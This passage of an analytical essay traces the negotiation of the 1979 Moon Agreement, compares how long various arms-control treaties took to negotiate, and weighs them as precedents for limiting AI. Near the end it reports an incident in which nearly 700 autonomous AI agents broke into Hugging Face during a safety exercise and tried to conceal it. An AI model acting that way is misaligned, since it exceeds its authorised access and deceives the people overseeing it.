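- **The United States** accepted common heritage but not a moratorium, meaning a ban on mining until such a regime existed.

*The Negotiation of the "Moon Agreement"* (Tuerk, 2009) describes a 1972 American proposal. If one-third of the parties reported that practical use of the resources had begun, or was likely to begin within two years, all the parties would meet to negotiate how to share the benefits. Until then, use would continue "unimpeded".

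Governments kept rewriting these positions for years. For 1974 alone, UNOOSA's index of the records lists draft texts from the United States, Bulgaria, India and Mongolia, among others. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* counts almost thirty drafts on natural resources and about fifteen on scope between 1972 and April 1978. In *A draft treaty on the moon* (1977), the Soviet jurist Dekanozov called the legal status of the resources "the main stumbling block". The Legal Subcommittee took the same view in the United Nations' *Report of the Legal Sub-Committee on the Work of Its Eighteenth Session* (1979), saying that solving this question could make the other two easier.

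### The Austrian compromise

Tuerk, Austria's delegate, drafted a compromise text in 1978 after informal consultations. It gave developing countries the phrase "common heritage of mankind" but tied its meaning to the agreement itself, and it left the rules on mining to a later negotiation. Tuerk says the drafters knew they were legislating for a distant future and had seen how much trouble the details were causing in the law-of-the-sea talks.

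The Legal Subcommittee had no time to consider the text that year, and governments needed to consult at home. By spring 1979 the United States, Britain and Japan were ready to accept it with few or no changes, as were two Soviet allies, Poland and Mongolia. Bulgaria and East Germany still saw difficulties in defining the legal status of the resources. Belgium said that common heritage was a moral and political idea with no precise legal meaning.

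A working group of all COPUOS members, under a Hungarian chairman, settled the text in four meetings between 26 June and 3 July. The last problem was how to word the common heritage principle. An earlier version had begun "For the purposes of this Agreement". The final version calls the Moon and its resources mankind's common heritage, but adds that this principle "finds its expression in the provisions of this Agreement". Marboe credits the change to Brazil. The new wording probably helped Moscow to consent, because it implied that "common heritage" meant only what the agreement itself provided.

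Each side had made concessions. The developing countries stopped insisting on a moratorium. The Soviet Union accepted common heritage. It also accepted, in substance, the American position on scope, since the agreement covers every celestial body in the solar system except the Earth. The United States gave up advance notice. The General Assembly commended the agreement on 5 December 1979 without a vote. According to the United Nations yearbook for that year, the Soviet delegation called it a balanced document that met the needs of all countries.

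### What Article 11 bars and what it postpones

Article 11 of the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* contains the rules on resources. The most important paragraphs are these:

- **Paragraph 1** declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind.
- **Paragraph 2** repeats the ban on national appropriation.
- **Paragraph 3** says that no state, organisation, company or person may own the surface, the subsurface or "natural resources in place".
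- **Paragraph 5** commits the parties to establish an international regime to govern exploitation "as such exploitation is about to become feasible".
- **Paragraph 7** sets the aims of that regime. They include orderly development, rational management and an equitable sharing of benefits, with special consideration both for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploring the Moon.
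- **Paragraph 8** requires all activities involving the resources to be compatible with those aims and with Article 6, which lets states take samples and use lunar materials to support scientific missions.

The article creates no agency and sets no royalties or production limits. It does not define "exploitation" or specify who decides when mining is about to become feasible or what happens if the parties cannot agree on a regime. Equitable sharing could mean a small fee or a large transfer of money and technology, so a government that joined would accept the principle without knowing how much it would have to give up.

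### Did it impose a moratorium on mining?

Neil Hosenball, NASA's general counsel and the chief American representative in COPUOS, told the committee that the text placed "no moratorium" on exploiting the resources before a regime existed. The United States had prepared this argument in April 1973, when it said that the words "in place" limited the ban on ownership to minerals still in the ground, so a company could own them once it had dug them up. Nobody contradicted either statement.

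In *Free Enterprise and the Proposed Moon Treaty*, Dula, a Houston lawyer who opposed the agreement, presents a case against this reading that comes largely from Leigh Ratiner, an expert on the seabed negotiations. Ratiner argued that paragraph 5 could reasonably mean that the regime had to come before any mining. Paragraph 8 seemed to support this, because the only interim use it clearly allowed was scientific. He also noticed that Hosenball had explained his statement by referring to "experimental beginnings" and "pilot operations", which are less than full commercial mining.

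Suppose a company from a member state extracts ice on the Moon before any regime exists. Article 6 allows it to supply water to a scientific station. The American statement also covers a small plant that tests whether mining would be profitable, although Ratiner doubted that a firm hoping for profit counted as a scientific investigator. On the American view, the extracted water is no longer "in place", so the company owns it and may sell it to anyone while governments negotiate. On Ratiner's view, such a sale has to wait for the second treaty, which any large group of states could delay.

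The American reading is better supported. Developing countries had asked for a moratorium and then dropped the demand, which would make little sense if the text already contained one. COPUOS also recorded its understanding that Article 7, which protects the Moon's environment, did not prohibit mining. But Ratiner thought that, whatever the treaty's legal meaning, no company would invest billions of dollars if most of the world disputed its right to the profits.

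### The American retreat

In September 1979, when Dula finished the first draft of his article, quick approval at the UN seemed certain. Opposition then grew in the United States, and he credits the L5 Society with organising it. The society campaigned for people to live and work in space, and its members hoped to build a settlement at L5, a point near the Moon's orbit. They feared the agreement would give other governments control over the materials they needed.

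On 30 October Frank Church, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Jacob Javits, its senior Republican, wrote to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. They warned that parts of the agreement "could prove damaging to our national economic and security interests" and asked him not to support opening it for signature. Three days later the Assembly's Special Political Committee approved it by consensus, so the American delegation evidently did not object. But a treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which this one had little chance of winning without the two senators' support, and the United States never signed it.

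The critics worried less about Article 11 than about what might follow it. The draft law-of-the-sea convention used much the same principles, and Ratiner said it would create a global mining monopoly, control production and require companies to hand over technology. He expected developing countries to demand the same for the Moon. He was predicting the terms of a treaty that did not exist, and he gave little weight to the clause favouring countries that had explored the Moon. His fear was still reasonable, because developing countries had said throughout the negotiations that the systems for the seabed and the Moon should match.

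The L5 Society's campaign drew attention to an agreement that might otherwise have passed through Washington quietly, but its effect is hard to judge. Similar mining rules kept the United States out of the law-of-the-sea convention, even though that convention offered other advantages the United States wanted. The Moon Agreement would therefore probably have met the same objection without the campaign.

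### Why did the Soviet Union not sign?

Dula described the agreement as a concession to the Soviet Union and the developing countries, and expected it to give them control over when and how companies could use the resources of space. The Soviet Union never signed it, which suggests that it did not see the agreement that way.

The Soviet government does not seem to have publicly explained its decision not to sign. It had opposed common heritage for most of the 1970s and may have approved the text only to avoid being blamed for blocking it. It also had little to gain, because the Outer Space Treaty already contained most of the military rules in the Soviet draft. The Moon Agreement extended the rule on peaceful use to orbits around the Moon, which the earlier treaty had left out, but neither power is known to have had military plans there. Once the United States had decided not to join, signing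 would have bound the Soviet Union without restricting its rival.

### The agreement today

The agreement needed only five ratifications and entered into force on 11 July 1984. Tuerk says the number was so low because governments saw the agreement as a set of rules valid for all states, including those that did not join. It had only 13 parties in 2009 and 18 in 2019. Saudi Arabia gave notice of withdrawal in 2023, which left 17, far fewer than the Outer Space Treaty has. Fukushima and Akiyama confirm that the United States, Russia and China had still not ratified the agreement in 2026.

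The American government has also rejected the idea that the agreement binds countries that have not joined it. In an executive order of April 2020, President Trump said that the United States did not consider the agreement "an effective or necessary instrument" for guiding commercial activity in space. He told the secretary of state to object if anyone treated it as customary law.

In 2008, a group of states that had joined the agreement argued that it allows commercial mining and leaves the details to be settled when they are needed. Tuerk thinks the agreement failed to gain support mainly because interest in lunar mining faded soon after 1979. He wrote the compromise, so he had reason to prefer this explanation to one that blamed the text. Fading interest explains why many countries felt little urgency, but not why the agreement met hostility in Washington, where opponents thought mining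 might come soon.

### Would superpower leadership have saved it?

Fukushima and Akiyama argue convincingly that COPUOS could adopt the agreement because many newly independent countries had joined the committee, which had 47 members by 1979. Their claim that the space powers had to accept provisions they disliked is weaker. Under the consensus rule, which Fukushima and Akiyama also describe, either power could have blocked the text, as the Soviet Union had done for years. The two governments more likely consented because approving the text did not oblige them to join.

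A joint American and Soviet draft would probably have been shorter and left mining out. The two governments disagreed about the common heritage principle, but neither wanted an international authority to control what it did on the Moon. Developing countries could have blocked such a draft in COPUOS. If they had accepted it, both powers might well have ratified it, but it would have added little to the Outer Space Treaty.

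The superpowers' absence also does not fully explain why the agreement's own supporters stayed away. Argentina, which first proposed treating lunar resources as common heritage, has never joined. Neither have Brazil, whose wording settled Article 11, or Egypt. India signed but has not ratified. Some of them may have seen no point in a mining agreement without the countries able to mine, but they could have joined with almost no downside if they had thought the principle worth defending.

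In the earlier treaties, each superpower gave up an option in return for the other's promise to do the same. No such exchange was possible over lunar resources, because the main demand came from countries that wanted a share of the proceeds but had no lunar programmes of their own to limit in return. If the United States and the Soviet Union had led the drafting, they could have produced a narrower treaty, but probably not one that settled who would profit from the Moon.

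## Were superpower-led treaties quicker to negotiate?

The Outer Space Treaty, the Seabed Treaty and ENMOD took between six months and a little over two years from the first formal draft to the General Assembly's approval. The Moon Agreement and the law-of-the-sea convention each took about nine years. But groups of smaller states have since finished treaties in a year or less without the United States, Russia or China. The two superpowers also led the negotiation of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took about eight years. The figures depend heavily on when one starts counting.

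### Timing the three treaties

In the table, a "common text" is the first version both powers accepted. For the Outer Space Treaty, this was the text Johnson announced on 8 December 1966; for the Seabed Treaty, the joint draft; and for ENMOD, the identical drafts.

| Treaty | First formal draft to Assembly approval | Common text to Assembly approval | Assembly approval to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
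| Outer Space Treaty | 6 months (16 June to 19 December 1966) | 11 days (from 8 December 1966) | Almost 10 months (to 10 October 1967) |
| Seabed Treaty | Almost 21 months (18 March 1969 to 7 December 1970) | 14 months (from 7 October 1969) | 17 months (to 18 May 1972) |
| ENMOD | 26 months (24 September 1974 to 10 December 1976) | Almost 16 months (from 21 August 1975) | Almost 22 months (to 5 October 1978) |

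The space treaty was the quickest on every measure and ENMOD the slowest. The two powers took almost six months to agree on space, about six and a half on the seabed and eleven on ENMOD. These differences are fairly small, and larger ones arose afterwards because negotiating the seabed and ENMOD texts with other governments took more than a year.

The eleven-day figure for the Outer Space Treaty is misleading, however, because COPUOS did most of its work on the rival drafts, before there was a common text, whereas the Geneva committee did most of its work afterwards.

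The UN calendar also makes the differences look larger than they were. The Assembly approved all three treaties in December, towards the end of its main annual session, so a text that missed one session usually had to wait a year for the next. If the two powers had finished the seabed treaty in autumn 1969, as they hoped, the negotiation would have taken about nine months instead of 21. They submitted the ENMOD drafts so late in the committee's 1975 session that it had little chance of finishing that year.

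How soon a treaty enters into force depends partly on how many ratifications it requires. The space treaty needed five, the seabed treaty 22 and ENMOD 20. ENMOD took effect without the United States. According to FAS's *Environmental Modification Convention*, the Senate did not consent until 28 November 1979, almost three years after the Assembly's vote and more than a year after the convention entered into force.

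### Starting the count earlier

Published estimates of how long the Outer Space Treaty took to negotiate vary widely. The Arms Control Association counts six months from the drafts of June 1966. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025) counts about two years, starting in 1965. The Space Studies Institute gives "about five years", assuming that serious negotiation began in 1962.

A starting date of 1959 would be too early, although Dembling and Arons trace some of the treaty's ideas to a UN committee that reported that year, more than seven years before the Assembly approved the text. The committee warned that claims to the Moon could cause serious problems, and it suggested that states had begun to accept a rule of free access to space. But it did not think that questions about settling or exploiting celestial bodies needed priority. The treaty became urgent later, as the Moon landings approached.

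The case for including the work of 1962 and 1963 is stronger. Between September 1962 and April 1963, four states sent COPUOS five proposals for what became the declaration of December 1963, the source of much of the Outer Space Treaty's wording. In 1964 and 1965, the Legal Subcommittee worked mainly on separate agreements about rescuing astronauts and paying for damage. Adding the fifteen months spent on the declaration to the six months in 1966 gives about 21 months, as long as the seabed treaty took from its first draft.

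The seabed treaty also has several possible starting dates. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs dates the "intense efforts" to the joint draft of 1969, 14 months before approval. FAS refers to "more than two years of negotiation", so it must be counting from before either power had submitted a draft. Malta made its request in August 1967, almost 40 months before approval.

If each count starts with the first relevant diplomatic step, the order of the three treaties reverses:

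- ENMOD took 29 months from the summit agreement of July 1974.
- The seabed treaty took almost 40 months from Malta's request.
- The space treaty took more than seven years from the 1959 report.

This ranking is no more reliable than the first. Measured from the resolution that Senator Pell had introduced by the spring of 1972, ENMOD took more than four and a half years, longer than the seabed treaty.

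Drafts have definite dates, which makes them easy to measure from, but this method leaves out the early stage of negotiation, which is often the slowest. VCDNP (2025), a research centre in Vienna, compares negotiations to climbing a hill, because compromises take time at first and talks speed up once the parties are over the top. A count that starts with a common superpower text may therefore cover only the faster, later stage.

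### How other treaties compare

The next table omits the time from a common superpower text because most of these treaties never had one. The figures for the Moon Agreement start from Argentina's 1970 draft, and those for the law of the sea start from the opening of the conference in 1973. For most of the other treaties, the dates come from Bennett, who uses the official start of negotiations or the first official proposal. These dates are accurate to about a year at best.

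| Treaty | Who led | Start to agreed text | Agreed text to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | United States and Soviet Union | About 3 years | 20 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union and Britain | About 3 years | Almost 3 years |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | No single state or group | More than 9 years | 4 years 7 months |
| Law of the Sea Convention, 1982 | No single state or group | About 9 years | Almost 12 years |
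| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1992 | United States and Soviet Union, with others | About 8 years | 4 years 8 months |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Canada and Norway | About 1 year | 17 months |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Norway, Ireland and New Zealand | About 1 year | 26 months |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | States without nuclear weapons | Less than 4 months | 3 years 6 months |

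The superpower-led treaties took from six months to eight years to negotiate. On average, they were quicker than the two UN agreements on resources but slower than the treaties led by smaller states.

Canada, Norway and their partners negotiated the ban on anti-personnel mines at four conferences. The first three lasted three or four days each, and the fourth lasted 18 days. The treaty took effect as quickly after adoption as the seabed treaty had, although it needed 40 ratifications instead of 22. The conference on the nuclear weapons ban opened in New York in March 2017 and adopted the text on 7 July.

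These coalitions negotiated quickly partly because they could proceed without the governments that objected. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the mine ban, and no state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty prohibiting them. Bennett thinks the nuclear ban has had very little practical effect so far. So its short negotiation achieved less than it seems, at least if the aim was to restrict the states that had the weapons.

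The superpowers had also reduced the number of governments they needed to satisfy by settling the main terms between themselves. In the Moon and law-of-the-sea talks, by contrast, governments that wanted international control of mining had to agree with governments that opposed it. Talks tend to go faster when fewer opponents have to agree, which may explain the table better than superpower leadership does. Bennett's interviewees, most of them diplomats and arms control specialists, similarly said that multilateral talks move at the pace of the slowest state.

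It is also unclear when to start counting for coalition treaties such as the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Bennett counts about three years from 2010 in his table, but writes in his text that negotiations began in 2012. Testimony published by openparliament.ca describes first discussions around 2000 to 2002, ten more years of work and then intensive negotiations in 2012 and 2013. The treaty took about one year or more than ten, depending on the starting date.

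### Other reasons why talks were quick

A short treaty with general rules is easier to finish than one with detailed procedures. In 1966 the Belgian delegate wanted "maximum results in a minimum time", and most of the Legal Subcommittee agreed to settle principles first. The Subcommittee had almost finished a detailed agreement on rescuing astronauts by October 1965, but it included only a broad article on the subject in the new treaty and left the rest for later. The space negotiators saved time partly by postponing work that other governments wanted to continue.

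Negotiators could not leave the details of the Chemical Weapons Convention for later, because many countries held the weapons, the ingredients also had civilian uses, and the parties had to destroy their stocks by a deadline. The convention's definitions fill twelve sub-paragraphs, while the Outer Space Treaty has no article of definitions. The negotiators held 26 sessions between 1984 and 1992 and spent much of that time on verification.

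Bennett's account of those talks shows how verification can cause delay. Neither superpower initially wanted inspectors on its own territory. The American delegation said it was open to inspections, because it expected the Soviets to refuse and wanted to criticise them for it. When the Soviets eventually agreed, the Americans had to reverse their position, which slowed the work further.

The three earlier treaties avoided most of this because none created a standing inspectorate. But strong verification does not always slow negotiations. The United States and Russia negotiated New START, their 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in about a year, although it provided for inspections and had about 90 sub-paragraphs of definitions. It had only two parties, both with decades of experience with similar agreements.

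The space negotiators could also reuse much of the 1963 declaration with little debate. ENMOD's negotiators had no such declaration, so they had to define both the forbidden techniques and how much harm a technique had to cause to fall under the ban. That work probably accounts for some of the extra time.

Military stakes may matter more than any of these. The two governments finished the seabed treaty in 21 months but could not agree to ban all nuclear tests, which diplomats had proposed since the 1950s. Unlike the seabed treaty, a complete test ban would have interfered with the development of new warheads. The United Nations adopted one only in 1996, after two to three years of formal negotiations and decades of scientific work on methods of detection.

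Bennett's finding that treaties on weapons of mass destruction have been the most successful group seems to contradict this. He suggests that governments devote more effort to such weapons and that fewer states are directly involved. But the danger of the weapons a treaty covers is a poor measure of what its negotiators had to give up. The Outer Space Treaty left both superpowers' nuclear arsenals intact, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricted countries that did not have nuclear weapons.

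Politics also affected the pace. The race to the Moon hurried the space talks, and the end of the Cold War helped complete the chemical weapons talks after years of deadlock. Bennett argues that shorter negotiations are more likely to succeed because there is less time for a war, an election or a change of staff to disrupt them. He accepts that governments may also finish quickly because they already agree. This second explanation seems stronger for the space treaty, because the two powers had supported most of its principles since 1963.

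### The talks that are missing

The tables include only treaties with finished texts, so they leave out negotiations that governments abandoned. Suppose two powers begin four negotiations, complete two of them in two years each and abandon the other two after ten years each. The average for the finished treaties would be two years, but the powers would have spent a total of 24 years negotiating to produce two treaties.

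The superpowers had failures of this kind. American and Soviet officials discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, but dropped it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact also held talks on reducing their forces in Central Europe. According to VCDNP, those talks were deadlocked for so long that the parties negotiated a new mandate in the mid-1980s, which led to a treaty on conventional forces in 1990. The treaty looks fairly quick if the count starts with the new mandate, but it took well over a decade if the deadlocked talks are included.

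The one-year figure for the mine ban also makes it look quicker to negotiate, because it leaves out the time spent on an earlier attempt. A previous convention on conventional weapons had failed to deal adequately with landmines, which led to the campaign for a separate treaty.

Bennett's sample adds to the problem because he chose it partly for success. He identified 35 arms control treaties and studied ten, which he selected for their ratifications, compliance and reduction of harm, and to include a range of types. This suits a study of how successful treaties came about, but it cannot show how often each method fails.

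The Outer Space Treaty and the Moon Agreement come closest to a fair comparison here, because the same committee, COPUOS, negotiated both by consensus. The first took six months from its opening drafts and the second more than nine years. The two powers' positions were much closer on the first, which supports the view that their agreement saved time. But the Moon Agreement also covered mining, and COPUOS was much larger by then. With only one pair of treaties, nobody can tell how much each cause contributed to the difference.

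The Mine Ban Treaty shows that governments can negotiate quickly without the superpowers, and the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that superpower leadership does not guarantee speed. But the cases are too few and too different to show whether superpower-led negotiations are usually faster.

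## How far are these treaties a precedent for limiting AI in advance?

The three treaties are a useful precedent for narrow rules about AI, such as a promise never to let it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but a poor one for limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Companies already sell these models, and the United States and China both want to lead in building them. Governments have agreed on little in either area. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026 but have not published a draft treaty.

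### Why space was easier to restrict before 1970

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why states manage to limit some military technologies and not others. They consider how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military form from its civilian one, and how widely armies and the economy use it. If the two forms look alike, other states need inspections to catch cheating. If the technology is widely used, inspectors may learn secrets unrelated to the treaty, so governments keep them out. They call the combination a "dead zone", where they expect arms control to fail.

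They tested the idea on 24 weapons technologies, treating some periods separately. Space technology had neither problem between 1957 and 1970. Satellites did only a few jobs, and military ones looked different from scientific ones. A 1966 American report on Soviet orbital bombs concluded that "it would be extremely difficult to conceal such a program". The Joint Chiefs warned that year that nobody could tell whether a given satellite was armed, but one bomb is easier to hide than a whole programme. American officials therefore thought they could rely on their own intelligence, and the Outer Space Treaty does not provide for inspections in orbit.

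In the 1970s spacecraft became more versatile, and both armed forces and businesses came to depend on them. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In the first round the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle among the banned systems. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. According to Vaynman and Volpe, such disagreements had stalled the talks well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

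This supports acting early, but the history of rockets suggests that a technology can also become easier to control with time. In 1964 the superpowers tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and were launched from well-known sites above ground. The United States therefore stopped asking for inspections, which made SALT I easier to conclude.

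Vaynman and Volpe predict "insurmountable challenges" in limiting AI. They expect military and civilian systems to look alike, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. They also expect governments to refuse access to that code, because it could reveal weaknesses in many other weapons and products. Their evidence for this is indirect, because their data set leaves out technologies that only improve other weapons, and that rule would probably exclude AI. The data set also has no separate category for seabed installations or weather modification, so it is less useful for studying the Seabed and Environmental Modification treaties.

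*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from other agreements, on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls. The lessons concern verification, enforcement, incentives to join and adapting to rapid technical change. The three treaties offer few lessons on most of these topics, since none has an inspectorate or strong enforcement.

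### Six conditions for an early ban

The negotiating history suggests that six conditions made an early ban easier to agree on or keep. The table applies them to a narrow use of AI and to the development of frontier models.

| Condition | The three treaties | AI deciding on nuclear launch | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet widely deployed | Yes, although the United States had tried rain-making | Yes, as far as is publicly known | No, companies sell the models |
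| Leading powers have little use for it | Mostly | Probably, although they may want AI in warning systems | No, both want to lead |
| Few can do it | Two states for space and the deep seabed, more for simple environmental methods | Nine nuclear-armed states | Mainly companies in two countries |
| Others can see a violation | Large programmes, but not every single weapon | Hardly at all before a launch | Large data centres, but not what they are used for |
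| Military use is separate from civilian use | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Governments hold the technology | Yes | Yes, although companies may supply software | No, mostly companies |

These conditions are not equally important. Difficulty detecting violations matters less if nobody is tempted to cheat, and having few actors helps little if each of them wants the technology.

### Keeping AI out of the launch decision

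In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification. Like ENMOD, it addressed conduct and did not restrict research or equipment.

A government could keep a simple promise of human control and still depend heavily on a machine. Suppose an AI system reports 200 incoming missiles, recommends a counter-attack and leaves the president four minutes to decide. If he approves the launch, a human has made the decision, but with almost no chance to check whether the warning was true. ENMOD's negotiators faced a similar problem with the words "widespread, long-lasting or severe", which meant little until the negotiators had agreed on measurements.

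Limits on AI would be harder to verify than any of the three treaties. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted inspections of civilian nuclear plants because inspectors would learn little there about the states' military forces. A narrow purpose is not enough to make inspection acceptable. Nuclear command systems, like those plants, have a narrow purpose, but an inspector might learn from them how to disable a country's deterrent.

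For technologies such as AI, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities and watch for its effects. They admit that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable after a season of cloud seeding, but it is little use after a nuclear launch. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would therefore rest mainly on each leader's wish to keep that decision. Because that wish is probably strong, leaders could easily promise to comply, but the ban would be open to the same criticism as the three treaties, that it prohibited only what nobody wanted to do.

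Even so, most nuclear powers voted against a resolution in the General Assembly's 2025 session that demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, but China did not. Some of the opposition may be because the resolution covers whole command systems, while the 2024 statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. By contrast, both superpowers supported the 1963 UN resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit, and three years later they were able to turn it into a treaty.

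The United States has also become less willing to discuss military AI at the UN. In 2024 the First Committee approved a general resolution on the subject by 165 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the Assembly adopted another resolution by 167 votes to 5. This time the United States voted against, although the resolution asked for little more than informal exchanges in Geneva.

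President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that they had agreed to keep humans involved when armed forces use AI. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he said at one point that the agreement covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at others that it covered only "major" actions or operations. Only the broad version would clearly apply to a single drone choosing a target.

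The Chinese account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention an agreement on military decisions. The two presidents also issued a declaration with Russian President Vladimir Putin that day. Its text, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI. The three governments gave no date for that dialogue and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

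### Autonomous weapons and the ban on blinding lasers

Weapons that select and attack targets without human approval are a harder case, because armies want them. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that, according to activists, some forces have already used such drones in a few places, although not widely. So a treaty could still count as a pre-emptive ban, but perhaps not for long. Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups want states to act before the weapons become too common to regulate easily. The State Department gave much the same reason for hurrying the seabed treaty in 1969.

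The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026. About 100 governments supported regulation, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them could block the text. After negotiating all night, they agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding.

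The Geneva committee of the 1970s also needed consensus, but its two most powerful members had brought the draft and wanted it adopted. Support from 100 other governments does not make up for the lack of such backing. The talks also suggest that acting early matters less than the interests of the major powers, since two leading military powers still refuse to give up the weapons even though they are not yet widespread.

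In 1995 the parties to the same convention adopted one of the best-known early bans, a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies were already using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol let them continue. It therefore banned one cruel use of a useful technology without banning the technology itself, much as the Outer Space Treaty had banned nuclear weapons in orbit but allowed satellites.

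The laser ban is probably a closer model for autonomous weapons than the three superpower treaties, because soldiers might use laser weapons in ordinary battles and lasers have many other uses. But the laser ban may have been easier to monitor than limits on autonomous weapons would be. Vaynman and Volpe class military lasers as easy to tell from civilian ones, but they say the same of drones only up to 2006. Autonomy adds a further difficulty because the same drone could attack with or without a person's approval, and an observer on the ground might see no difference.

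### Frontier AI development

A limit on developing frontier AI would resemble the three treaties mainly in having two leading powers. The United States and the Soviet Union were far ahead of everyone else in space in 1966, and the United States and China lead in AI now. An agreement between those two governments might therefore cover most frontier AI development, at least for a while.

The United States and China are in less equal positions on AI, though, than the superpowers were on orbital weapons in 1967. Neither superpower had bombs in orbit then, so each gave up an option in return for the same promise from the other. A limit on AI would either preserve the American lead, which China would dislike, or help China to close the gap. Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States was far ahead and meant to stay there, according to the Russian report *Россия добилась принятия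 в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (CNews, 2026). At a Security Council meeting that month, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation.

China's position may be sincere, but a country that is behind also has a selfish reason to want limits. Kissinger suspected Moscow of the same motive in 1974, but the two powers still agreed on ENMOD.

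Another difference is that governments ran the space programmes of the 1960s, whereas companies build the leading AI models. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty partly addresses this by making each state responsible for what its companies do in space. Governments could accept the same responsibility for AI, but they would need laws and staff to meet it. They would also depend on the companies' experts to explain the technology, much as most delegations in Geneva depended on the two superpowers in 1975. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for researchers to take a leading part in military AI agreements, although many of them work for the companies that such agreements would restrict.

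The hardest problem is deciding what to ban. The drafters of the Outer Space Treaty could ban a particular payload without banning rockets. A general-purpose AI model's harmful abilities can't be separated out in this way, because the same skill that helps engineers find and repair a weakness in a hospital's software can also help someone attack the hospital. The treaty is a better precedent for banning particular uses of AI than for slowing its development as a whole.

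Many governments also care about who benefits from AI, as they did about the seabed and the Moon. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December. The resolution calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and warns against a monopoly by a few states and companies. Western governments particularly objected to its passages on sharing technology and aiding development. It excludes military uses, so this debate is separate from the one over weapons, as the debate over seabed minerals was. That separation may help a narrow military agreement, but it would be hard to maintain for frontier AI, because an army and a business can use the same model.

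### The American and Chinese dialogue

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue with China on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the announcement did not specify when the channel would open, what would count as an incident or what information each side would share.

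Nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes the case and quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks such unauthorised access would be a likely reason for the two governments to use the planned channel. He adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to be used mainly for incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

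The channel is closer to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis than to any of the three treaties, because it would help governments manage an accident without forbidding anything. On 10 November Bessent described a slightly wider agenda, including an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

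A modest start can still lead to a treaty. At the July 1974 summit the superpowers also promised only talks, and they submitted identical drafts thirteen months later. But that promise concerned a form of warfare that neither government valued highly. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said after the summit that a technological lead for American laboratories was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of September may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

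### Are the three treaties the closest analogue?

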